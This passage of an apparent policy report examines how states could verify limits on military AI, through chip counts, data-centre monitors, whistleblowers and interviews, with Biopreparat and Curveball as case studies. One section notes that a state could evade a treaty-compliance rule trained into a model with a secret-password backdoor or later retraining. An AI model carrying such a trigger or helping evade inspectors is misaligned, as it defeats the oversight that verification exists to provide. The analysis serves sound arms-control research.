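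A rival can use these totals to estimate the maximum size of a hidden project, because a country cannot secretly run more chips than it has made, bought, rented or smuggled. The totals are much less useful for detecting a single site, because a 10 per cent error in the 2025 figure would be about 80,000 chips, more than Epoch AI expects in all of Horinger's Building 6.

Sales records can add the buyer's name. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips to China, and Bessent said in November that the best Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy was the H200, which few of them were ordering. But the buyer is not always the user, because Chinese organisations can rent computing power in data centres abroad. American officials moved to restrict such rentals that same month. The chip seller's records would identify the data centre's owner but not its customers.

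Domestic military work is even harder to trace this way, because an army can borrow time on a company's chips without anyone selling or moving them.

### Monitors inside the data centre

The methods described so far all work at least partly from a distance. Finding out what the chips are doing requires devices inside the data centre, and the state that owns it has to agree to their installation.

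The simplest device would make a chip report its location. The chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the servers time its replies. If a reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key to prove its identity, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage that the method may reveal only a general location, because this protects secrets. The method would help to catch chips smuggled to another country, but it would not distinguish a commercial data centre from an army base in the next town.

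Inspectors could also limit how much data passes in and out of a group of chips. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange corrections to the model, but a finished model sends out only a modest amount of text when it answers questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. Such a group could still run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. The limit would therefore restrict training but not military use, because the slow connection could carry a list of targets as easily as civilian text.

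*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more intrusive options. Security features built into chips could record the chips' activity for confidential analysis. Network taps, which both sides would examine beforehand, could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the owner had declared. Power meters and similar sensors could check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done.

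Features built into chips would give the clearest view, but each side would have to trust the other's suppliers. An American inspector would hardly rely on a security feature designed by Huawei, and Chinese officials would feel the same about Nvidia's. Taps and meters avoid part of this problem because technicians could add them to existing chips.

Armed forces would probably resist all of these devices. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its three main military biological laboratories, and a general with secret AI systems would have similar reasons to refuse a foreign device connected to them. Baker and colleagues put a lot of effort into methods for checking a claim without exposing the models or data behind it. If these methods worked, armed forces would lose their best excuse for refusing, though they might still have unstated reasons to refuse.

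### Checking declared work

Under compute accounting, a data centre would keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would pick some entries and run part of that work again on computers both sides trusted. If the results matched, they could accept the entries and subtract the hours recorded there from the total the chips could have worked. The owner would then have to show that the remaining hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

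A lower limit on training is harder to verify. Horinger's chips can together perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second at low numerical precision. At half that speed, to allow for the usual inefficiencies of training, the site would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. That is about 1/2,500 of a year's work, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the site's computing. A limit of 10²⁶ would be nearer to the scale of the largest models. Horinger would take about two weeks to reach it, and inspectors would notice an unexplained gap of that length much more easily.

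Accounting can also show more about the purpose of AI work than any other technical method, because it lets inspectors check which models, data and code a site used. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that states might verify this way. A model trained on thousands of labelled photographs of tanks would be hard to explain as civilian work. A general-purpose model would be much harder to judge, since a haulage company and an army's supply corps might use the same one.

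Governments might also want to test each other's models directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest running these tests in a sealed part of the chip that would execute only code both sides had approved. Inspectors would need proof that the model they were testing was the one in use. Even with that proof, the test could not reveal an altered copy in another building.

These checks mostly cannot detect small projects. Baker and colleagues deal only with work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less computing than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Even the 16 chips that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites would draw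 only about 24 kilowatts if they used as much power per chip as Colossus, about as much as ten electric kettles.

### How soon these methods could work

The papers on verification are fairly frank about how much of this technology is unfinished.

| Method | Access it requires | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | In use now, though Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement |
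| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Entry to data centres | Scher and Thiergart: could begin immediately |
| Chips that report their location | New chips, or an extra processor beside old ones | Scher and Thiergart: probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Limits on data connections | Entry, but no view of the code | Scher and Thiergart: probably possible with minor changes to existing technology |
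| Secure processors beside AI chips | Devices attached to the chips | Scher and Thiergart: one version could probably be ready for fitting in under two years |
| Network taps and power sensors | Devices inside the data centre | Baker and colleagues: probably possible to evade without substantial further research |
| Re-running declared work | A computing centre that both sides trust | Scher and Thiergart: "a tall order" |

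Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but they also say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research. Both can be true because inspectors who can enter a building don't need much of the missing technology. The first conclusion therefore depends on access, which the Trilateral process failed to secure for military sites.

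The November 2024 estimate of under two years for secure processors was for how long the work would take once it began. In 2026 Scher listed 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and described some as still unready. Baker and colleagues think only the methods that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, need little preparation.

Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I, the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other instruments, and forbade interference with them. An AI agreement could include the same terms. This would protect remote monitoring without requiring new devices, but it would not reveal any more of what happens inside buildings.

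### Data centres and fermentation plants

A data centre, like one of Biopreparat's fermentation plants, contains general-purpose machines that can do real civilian work for customers. Most importantly for secrecy, the owners of either can put it to military use without changing the outside of the building. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its hardware, location and owner or operator, and notes that the same site may experiment with models, train them or run them. The definition does not depend on what the models are for, which satellite images cannot show.

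Large AI sites are harder to hide than Biopreparat's plants, which used standard equipment and could pass for ordinary factories. A site with 100,000 AI chips needs as much electricity as a smelter, and its chips come from one of the most concentrated supply chains in industry. The Soviet Union hid the purpose of some forty Biopreparat sites, but it would be very hard to conceal forty AI sites on the scale of Horinger today, when a private research group can see whether the fans on each new building are turning.

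This advantage disappears when the work is small. A team that adapts an existing model may need only a few racks of equipment in an ordinary building, which would be no easier to detect than a microbiology laboratory.

Data centres are also harder to interpret than weapons plants once inspectors get inside. Visitors to Biopreparat's sites found a dented test chamber and space for weapon-filling lines. A military AI project need not leave such physical traces, because server racks look the same whatever they are used for. The evidence is in the code, the data and the orders.

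A data centre can also switch from civilian to military work faster than Biopreparat could. Alibek estimated that Biopreparat would have needed ten to fourteen days to supply anthrax for missiles. A data centre that already has the right model could stop serving civilian customers and start analysing intelligence within minutes. The nearest AI equivalent of the Soviet "seed" cultures is a trained model's file, which an army could keep on a few drives and load into any suitable data centre. Civilian computing capacity is therefore also mobilisation capacity, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

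DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site under construction in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reports. By the arithmetic above, the chips would draw around 340 megawatts with cooling, so satellites should be able to follow the building work and give a rough idea of the site's capacity. Satellite images could not, however, show what DeepSeek intends to do with the chips. People familiar with the project said the company plans to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them.

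## What insiders can show about hidden military AI work

Someone who works on a military AI project may be able to say what it is for, who ordered it and what the staff have to hide. Satellites and power meters cannot show any of this. But insiders are useful only if they know the purpose of the work and will take a serious risk to report it, and a hidden AI project may employ very few people like that.

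### What only people could report

Engineers who adapt a model for an army choose the data and check the results, so they know whether the model is learning to sort parcels or pick targets. Lawyers and accountants may know who the customer is, since an army that rents time on a company's chips signs a contract and gets a bill.

An order to give inspectors a false account of a model, like the answers Biopreparat's staff had to memorise in 1988, would be even better evidence than the software itself, because it is harder to explain innocently. An order only to keep quiet proves little, since companies and armies have many legitimate secrets.

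Insiders also matter for research on algorithms, the methods used to train and run models, because about half of recent improvements came from experiments too small to detect. Scher notes, however, that researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a witness may be able to point to documents. Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

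In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rate how well states could check compliance with different kinds of agreement. They think states could check rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. They recommend monitoring equipment for computing in data centres, but if a state refuses it, its rivals have to rely on spies and informants.

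Baker and colleagues list who would know about different violations. A secret data centre would have the most witnesses, including builders, guards, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and people in finance. If a state misused a data centre it had already declared, the witnesses would be the researchers, the officials in charge and the people who manage the computers. A false description of a model might involve only some researchers and their superiors. Unfortunately, this means that the most insiders know about the violations that satellites can already detect fairly well, and the fewest know when a small team quietly adapts a civilian model for war.

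### Google's staff and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The work was part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that was already public, but Google's role became public only when employees objected and the press found out in early 2018.

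Fortune (2018) reported that by April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

Google confirmed the contract, but executives said the work was "non-offensive" and would help save lives. The protesters thought it could help the military choose people to kill. Both descriptions could be accurate, because software that finds a vehicle in a video doesn't fire at it, but an officer might use the result to order a strike. The engineers could establish who the customer was and what the software did, but not how every commander would use it.

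Maven is an encouraging example of insiders speaking up, but it was an easy case. The staff were criticising a lawful contract in a country with a free press, and they could discuss it with thousands of colleagues. A team with security clearances, working on something its government had promised not to do, would have none of these advantages.

Employees may also have less influence now. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that staff appeared to have limited leverage over a new Pentagon AI contract. A failed protest can still reveal a contract, so the loss of influence matters less for detection than for the protesters, but it could discourage other employees from speaking out.

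### Israeli officers and Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described an AI system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

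The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It said the system in question was simply a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army had already acknowledged using another AI system, the Gospel, to help produce targets.

Despite the denial, both sides described a computer system that analysts consulted for information about suspected militants. They disagreed about whether the system itself judged who was a militant and how carefully people checked its results. The accounts of six witnesses with direct experience are good evidence of what happened in their own units, but the public does not know the witnesses' names and cannot see the records that would show how typical those units were.

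A satellite or aerial photograph can show a destroyed house, but not how a resident's name got on to a target list or how long an officer spent checking it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Anyone who wanted to check whether the two countries were keeping to that agreement would also need evidence of how such decisions were made, which insiders can provide.

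### Protected whistleblowing

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent seemed to have some moral motive. A third or more also had a grudge.

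Employers or others retaliated against the whistleblowers in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases, and four people received death threats. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their own organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. Both had leaked classified American documents and went to prison.

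Beri and Baker acknowledge an obvious bias in the sample. The sample contains only famous people who succeeded in reporting something, and most of the cases are American. It shows a lot about what whistleblowers go through, but nothing about how many employees knew of similar wrongdoing and kept quiet.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid governments and employers from punishing anyone who reports a violation in good faith. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, set up anonymous channels, and require member states to offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. The provision for families matters because Pasechnik's wife and children could join him only after he had fled, and Alibek returned to Moscow to fetch his family.

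American law has precedents for admitting such people. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could use its existing S visas for informants to admit people who report AI violations abroad.

Rewarding insiders with money is harder. The American financial regulator, the SEC, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government that breaks a treaty usually pays no fine, so there would be no money to share with the whistleblower. Scher and colleagues also warn that rewards might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

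A whistleblower must also be able to send a message, which is hard if the state watches the building and has tampered with the computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits in person:

1. Inspectors secure an office near the workplace.
2. The state under inspection periodically sends all the relevant employees there, so that nobody attracts attention by going.
3. Every visit lasts the same time, whether or not the employee has anything to report.
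4. Each employee reads what the employer has declared about his or her work, on a computer that both sides guard but whose screen only the employee can see.
5. The employee tells the inspectors whether the declaration is true.

This would help even someone who didn't know about a violation. An engineer might notice, for example, that the declaration left out a month of work. But the procedure depends on the state sending the right people. Baker and colleagues admit that a state might defeat it by dividing up the work and choosing loyal staff. Biopreparat divided up its work using several levels of clearance, and few people at the lower levels could have contradicted an official declaration with any confidence.

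Scher and Thiergart rate both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Setting up an office and a telephone line is probably feasible in that time, but people inside a secret military project are much less likely to trust them by then.

### Interviews by inspectors

An interview can reveal something that the person did not intend to report. Inspectors can ask several people the same question and look for contradictions, or check whether a supposed engineer knows what an engineer should. The best example from Biopreparat is the 1991 visit to Vector, where technicians who were not whistleblowers talked about smallpox work and their superiors then contradicted them.

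Inspectors would need to know whom to ask for. Baker and colleagues suggest using publications and social media to identify a project's staff, and checking whether the state presents as many people as such work normally takes. If the state sent impostors, each one could also expose the deception.

The proposals differ on who should be present at an interview. Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's own government to oversee it, to prevent misconduct. Scher and Thiergart want a neutral place and guarantees of safety, and Baker and colleagues want private conversations. A government can reasonably worry that foreign inspectors will seek military secrets or try to recruit its staff. But a witness is unlikely to accuse that government while one of its officials is listening. Limiting the questions in advance, as Baker and colleagues propose, would address part of the government's worry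 without making witnesses less willing to speak.

Interviews have some support in international law, since the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to talk to staff at the sites they visit. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown that they work for screening people. He thinks that even a weak signal might justify further investigation. The risks are that inspectors would trust the results too much, or that an authoritarian state would use lie detectors against its own citizens.

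Scher's list also includes a less demanding measure. Five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that their organisation was doing no forbidden research. He thinks a highly competent violator could easily defeat this. It would at least force several people to lie in writing, and anyone who refused to sign would know that something was wrong.

### National intelligence

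Intelligence agencies can look for violations without permission by recruiting sources, intercepting messages, breaking into computers and following payments. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret AI projects. This is an expert opinion, based on an informal judgement of costs and benefits rather than a test. It fits the history of Biopreparat, where British intelligence gained its best source because he contacted an embassy.

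International inspectors often depend on such help. Scher and colleagues note that member states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency information on secret nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. An AI inspectorate would probably need such help too, since no government is likely to let an international body run its own spies.

An agency that relies on a source with access has to keep that source safe, which limits what it can tell anyone else. Britain kept Pasechnik's name from the public for more than three years. A government that accuses a rival on secret evidence is asking other countries to take its word, which Baker and colleagues count as one of the method's main weaknesses. They suggest that a smaller country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. But each also has an interest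 in exaggerating what it finds.

Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence service would notice most large secret projects that use many researchers and chips. They are less confident about small ones, and say it may be impossible to gather intelligence on work inside military facilities. Their draft treaty would therefore let members request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, based on a tip from a spy or whistleblower. However, the treaty's council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

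### What the law protects now

Current whistleblower laws offer little to someone who knows about classified military AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report dangers or violations of the law. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act.

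SB 53 applies to catastrophic risks, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a secret Pentagon contract is mostly outside the law. Where SB 53 applies, it protects people from their employers, but a state law cannot permit anyone to disclose federal secrets.

Federal law separately lets employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies take classified concerns to an inspector general and, under certain conditions, to the intelligence committees of Congress. This could stop a violation that the president or Congress did not know about, but it is of little use if they ordered the violation. The law also does not allow anyone to tell a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

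The European Union has extended its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act, but the Act does not cover AI exclusively for military use. A Chinese engineer who gave military secrets to foreign inspectors would risk prosecution for a very serious crime. According to Scher and colleagues, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection agreements do not protect informants from their own governments either.

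An AI treaty would therefore need to change national law to make it legal to report violations to the inspectors, even when the information is secret. Scher adds that leaders could publicly order their officials to report violations, including any that a superior had commanded. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger told all the agency's employees to report activities outside its charter. Such an order would be more effective if people could see that those who obeyed it kept their jobs.

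### The arithmetic of silence

A simple calculation shows how long a secret might last. Suppose each person in a project has the same chance, *r*, of coming forward in any year, and that each decides independently. If there are *N* people and the project lasts *t* years, the chance that nobody comes forward is:

(1 − r)^(N × t)

Biopreparat had roughly 30,000 staff for 15 years before Pasechnik left. That is one senior defector in 450,000 person-years, or about 2.2 per million. A secret AI project employing 1,000 people for three years would total 3,000 person-years. The chance of at least one defector would be 0.7 per cent at Biopreparat's rate and 49 per cent at a hundred times that rate.

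Real AI projects give an idea of how many people may be involved. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though these lists leave out many support staff. The table gives the chance that at least one person comes forward within three years.

| People in the project | At Biopreparat's rate | At 100 times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 1.3% |
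| 100 | 0.07% | 6% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 1,254 (Gemini) | 0.8% | 57% |

These figures are less precise than they look, because they are based on a single defector. One defector in 450,000 person-years gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.06 to 12 defectors per million person-years. For the project of 1,000 people, the corresponding range for the chance of a defector is about 0.02 to 4 per cent.

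A larger problem is that most of Biopreparat's 30,000 staff had nothing to reveal. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive. If the share was the same across Biopreparat, only about 210 people officially knew its purpose. One defector from that group in 15 years is a rate of about 310 defections per million person-years, 140 times the first estimate.

So the hundredfold rate is not far-fetched for people who know what they are working on. A thousand fully informed people would have about a 60 per cent chance of producing a defector within three years. But the chance depends mainly on how many staff know the project's purpose. If the AI project were as strictly divided as Vector, only seven of its 1,000 staff would know, and the chance would fall back to 0.7 per cent.

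Even 210 is a poor count of the possible defectors. It leaves out the many scientists without clearance who guessed the truth, and it includes people who knew but could not travel abroad. Few of those who knew could travel, and Pasechnik could leave only because Alibek approved his trip. If only about 20 of them could have left, the rate for that group would be about ten times higher still.

Insiders influence each other's decisions about whether to speak out. Thousands of Google employees signed the same letter partly because their colleagues had, while one arrest might silence a whole laboratory. The rate at which insiders come forward also changes with events. Alibek and others left within three years of Pasechnik, as the Soviet state fell apart, so the average rate over Biopreparat's first 15 years would have been a poor predictor of the rate over the next three.

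### What raises or lowers the rate

AI researchers are much freer than Soviet microbiologists were. Many can change employers, move abroad and publish their work, and those at commercial companies can criticise their employers in public. They are also few enough for a foreign agency to follow. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced models. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same unnamed institute, their former colleagues would probably notice.

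The small size of the field can also discourage people from reporting. Beri and Baker point out that whistleblowers in such a close community might lose their friends as well as very well-paid careers. In their sample, fear of losing social standing put off at least 47 per cent, slightly more than the 43 per cent who feared retaliation. At least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on a report.

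A military project could remove most of the freedoms that civilian researchers have by requiring clearances, forbidding travel, and monitoring phones and computers. It could also choose people who believed in the work, and many would need little persuading. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward partly out of fear that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, including themselves. An engineer who builds targeting software may instead think it protects the country, as Pasechnik at first thought his own work did.

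Scher suggests installing monitoring software on researchers' computers and having them work in secure sites without personal phones, so that inspectors could detect forbidden research. But if the state controlled the equipment, it could use the same tools to find out who was talking to the inspectors.

### When AI systems do the research

The number of possible witnesses may fall sharply as AI systems take over more of the work, because copies of a model do not attend conferences, fall out with managers or seek asylum as human researchers can. Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

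If automation cut the 1,000-person project to 50 people, the chance that someone would come forward within three years would drop from 49 per cent to about 3 per cent, even at a hundred times Biopreparat's rate. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as senior managers, overseers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. The managers would know the project's purpose but would also be among the most carefully chosen, while a maintenance worker might know only that the building used a lot of power.

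Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, since intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, though the inspectors would first have to find the computers.

Scher and Thiergart discuss another response, which is to train models not to help anyone break international agreements. Developers already write rules for how their models should behave, and governments could agree to add this one. A model that obeyed it would refuse, for example, to design a way of training a forbidden system across many small data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI engineers could also be required to report violations, which would make them "AI whistleblowers".

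The idea is attractive because the rule would apply to every copy of the model. But a state's engineers could try to get round it by training the model to ignore the rule whenever it received a secret password, or by retraining it after the inspectors had left. Most research on preventing such retraining assumes an attacker who spends less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, but a government might be willing to spend more than the full amount.

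Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check that the developers had included the rule, then confirm that the model in use was the one they had checked. Scher and Thiergart do not think current tests can show how a model is inclined to behave, so questioning the model would not be enough. They also note that treaties change, which makes this rule harder to teach than a fixed ban on helping to make biological weapons. Governments might also reject the rule because it would put a treaty above their own interests. Scher and Thiergart tentatively estimate that the method would take between one and a hundred years to develop.

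Baker and colleagues reply that somebody would have to remove the rule or leave it out, and that those people could then report it. This is true, but it might take only a few engineers. If ten people knew, and each was a hundred times as likely to talk as a member of Biopreparat's staff, the chance that at least one would talk within three years would be about 0.7 per cent.

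## Weighing an insider's report against technical evidence

Anyone looking for hidden military AI work will usually have to judge from incomplete evidence, such as a few ambiguous photographs and one person's alarming account. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows how much each piece of evidence should change the estimated probability that an accusation is true.

### Bayes' rule and an invented case

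The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A 10 per cent chance is one chance for and nine against, so the odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. When a report comes in, the new odds are:

odds before the report × (chance of the report if the charge is true ÷ chance of the report if the charge is false)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If the report would be equally likely whether the site was innocent or guilty, the ratio is 1 and the report is worthless as evidence, however alarming it sounds. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

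Suppose that two countries have banned the training of AI models that choose targets for weapons. One of them has a declared civilian data centre, and analysts in the other think there is a 10 per cent chance that the centre does the banned work.

Satellite images show a new fence and extra guards. The analysts would expect these at 60 per cent of data centres with secret military work, but at 50 per cent of ordinary ones, since companies worry about thieves. The factor is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. Then an engineer at the site reports that her team is training a targeting model. The analysts find her credible and think such a report is ten times more likely if the charge is true. Later a second engineer says the same. The last two rows of the table cover the two possibilities, that he found out for himself or that he only heard it from her.

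| Evidence | Factor | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| Ambiguous images | 1.2 | 0.13 | 12% |
| First insider | 10 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Second insider, independent | 10 | 13.3 | 93% |
| Second insider, repeating the first | 1.5 | 2.0 | 67% |

A repeated story is still slight evidence, because a colleague who knows the first engineer believed her. But the gap between 67 and 93 per cent depends entirely on whether the second engineer had his own knowledge, so the analysts should find that out before they buy more photographs. They would need 27 independent clues as weak as the fence to match the combined evidence of the fence and two independent engineers, and 27 photographs of one site are hardly independent.

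The starting estimate also matters. If the analysts had begun at 1 per cent, the images and the first engineer's report would have raised their estimate to only 11 per cent. A report from a second, independent engineer would then have raised it to 55 per cent.

The factor of 10 is a judgement that depends on how many people tell false stories. If a guilty site has a 9 per cent chance of producing a true witness in a year, and any site has a 1 per cent chance of attracting a false one, a report is about ten times likelier at a guilty site than at an innocent one. If offers of money and asylum raised the chance of a false witness to 5 per cent and attracted no more true ones, the factor would fall to 2.8, and the first engineer's report would raise the estimate only to 27 per cent. That assumption is pessimistic, since rewards should attract true witnesses too, but it shows that the strength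 of a report as evidence depends heavily on screening out false witnesses.

A witness's factor can also vary by claim. Alibek's would be high for his claims about the plant he ran at Stepnogorsk, but not much above 1 for those about the epidemics in China, which he had only read about.

The same rule applies when no evidence turns up. Defections from Biopreparat were so rare that silence from insiders is only weak evidence of innocence, but a satellite search that finds nothing can be much stronger evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might fail below that. A thorough search that found no undeclared 100-megawatt site would therefore be a good reason to think there wasn't one.

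### Curveball

In November 1999 an Iraqi arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where he was known by the codename Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified papers on the case, reports that CBS News identified him in 2007 as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

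In October 2002 American intelligence agencies, relying mainly on Curveball's word, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month and found none. Two trailers that the CIA and the DIA publicly identified as weapons plants had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

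President Bush appointed a commission to find out what had gone wrong, and the Senate Intelligence Committee held its own inquiry. They found that American officials had skipped or ignored several basic checks.

Nobody in the American government had properly established who Curveball was. The DIA's human intelligence service told the commission that it was only a "conduit" for his reports and that the analysts who read them should judge whether he was credible. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. After the war, investigators learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret work began there. He also claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was out of Iraq at the time.

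The Germans also refused to let American officials question Curveball, saying he spoke no English. The one American official who met him before the war found that he spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. According to Prados's summary of the Senate report, this official was not sure that Curveball was who he said he was. Curveball had spoken in English and Arabic, the Germans had translated his words into German, and the Americans had translated them back into English. When the CIA interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the contradictions in his story.

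One of those contradictions had been visible before the war. Curveball had described trailers moving in and out of a particular site, but overhead images showed a wall across their path. Analysts set this aside, and some speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive American intelligence. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, but an analyst who treats the failure to find a laboratory as proof that it is well hidden has no way of discovering that it doesn't exist.

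The support for his story was also much weaker than it looked. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports that all came from one man, Curveball. If an analyst had treated them as 100 independent clues, each raising the odds by a factor of only 1.2, together they would have raised the odds by a factor of more than 80 million. Nobody did that calculation, but the October estimate gave a similar impression by attributing the mobile laboratories to "multiple" sources. Besides Curveball, three people had provided one report each. The DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator, and another took back his story after the war.

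A CIA memorandum of December 2002 listed as another apparent confirmation that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that it worked. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had made only drawings. Even a working model would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible, because the contractors had started from Curveball's own description.

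Officials still dispute who received which warnings. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said he had passed on doubts about Curveball that a German representative shared with him privately in autumn 2002. The CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, denied hearing them. Shortly before Powell's speech, a CIA official wrote in an email that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if a colleague had real reservations. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* found no sign that anyone gave that warning. UN inspectors also gathered evidence against Curveball's account shortly before the war, but the White House ignored it, according to the same paper's *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*.

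### Why Pasechnik's evidence was better

The British verified Pasechnik's identity within hours, questioned him in person for months and visited his institute fifteen months after he defected. The Americans did none of this with Curveball before they relied on him.

Some of the tests that Pasechnik passed would not have caught Curveball, though. CIA analysts defended Curveball because his account was detailed, technically sound and consistent with earlier intelligence, all of which also counted in Pasechnik's favour. A clever liar can pass these tests, so they deserve only a modest factor, much smaller than the one for proof that Pasechnik had directed the institute.

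The Americans could hardly have interviewed Curveball's old employer in Baghdad before the invasion. But they could have refused to express high confidence until they had met Curveball himself, and they already had the photographs of the wall.

Their starting estimate also made them easier to convince. Iraq had made biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, and American agencies had badly underestimated how many. Embarrassment over that mistake helped to push the starting estimate up. If an analyst already thought there was a 70 per cent chance of a current programme, even a source with a factor of 2 would have raised it to 82 per cent.

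### Insiders and instruments compared

| | Insiders | Technical means |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Unpredictable: the first Biopreparat defector came after 15 years | Regular at known sites, often within weeks |
| Coverage | What one person saw or heard | Large sites and total chip numbers; poor for small clusters |
| Knowledge of purpose | Good, if the person has read the orders or done the work | Usually poor from outside |
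| False alarms | Lies, rumours and exaggeration | Ordinary activity that looks suspicious |
| Planted deception | False defectors and forged documents | Decoys, camouflage and hidden power supplies |
| Use as public proof | Weak if the source must stay anonymous | Others can check the images, but may dispute what they mean |

Instruments and public records still miss a great deal. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but had identified the buildings that held only 15 per cent of the total. That search covered only large facilities, so a government with spies and customs records should do better. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and some of them could be at hidden sites.

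Insider reports and technical evidence can also miss some of the same projects. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a smaller facility has fewer employees and a lower public profile as well as a smaller building. Combining the two kinds of evidence therefore helps less with a small project than with a large one, because both may be missing.

Either kind of evidence can mislead a government that wants to make a public case. Powell told the Security Council about an Iraqi eyewitness whom nobody there could question, and showed drawings of laboratories that nobody had photographed. CIA officers had warned that exposing Curveball could get his family in Iraq killed, a danger that genuine sources also face.

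### The case for relying mainly on insiders

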